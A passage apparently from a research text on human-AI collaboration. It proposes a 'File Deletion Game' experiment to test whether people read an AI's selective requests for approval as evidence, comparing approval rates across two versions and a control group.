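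These experiments also provide little evidence on whether people draw conclusions from an AI's decision to act, ask or stay silent, although the models' results often depend on people doing so. In most of the experiments, the AI makes a prediction in every case, so people can't learn anything from the fact that it made one.

The File Deletion Game could provide a simple test of whether people use an AI's request as evidence. In the version where legacy code loses 6 and the AI asks only about modern code, participants would know the payoffs and the AI's rule, but not the type of code. On version 2.0, they should approve if they understand what the request implies and refuse if they ignore it. On version 1.0, they should refuse either way, so requests there would identify people who approve everything. A second group could play with an AI that asks about every piece of code. If approvals on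 version 2.0 were no more common in the first group than in the second, participants would not be using the request as evidence, and the team would lose most of the 5/4 that the AI's selective requests could have earned.
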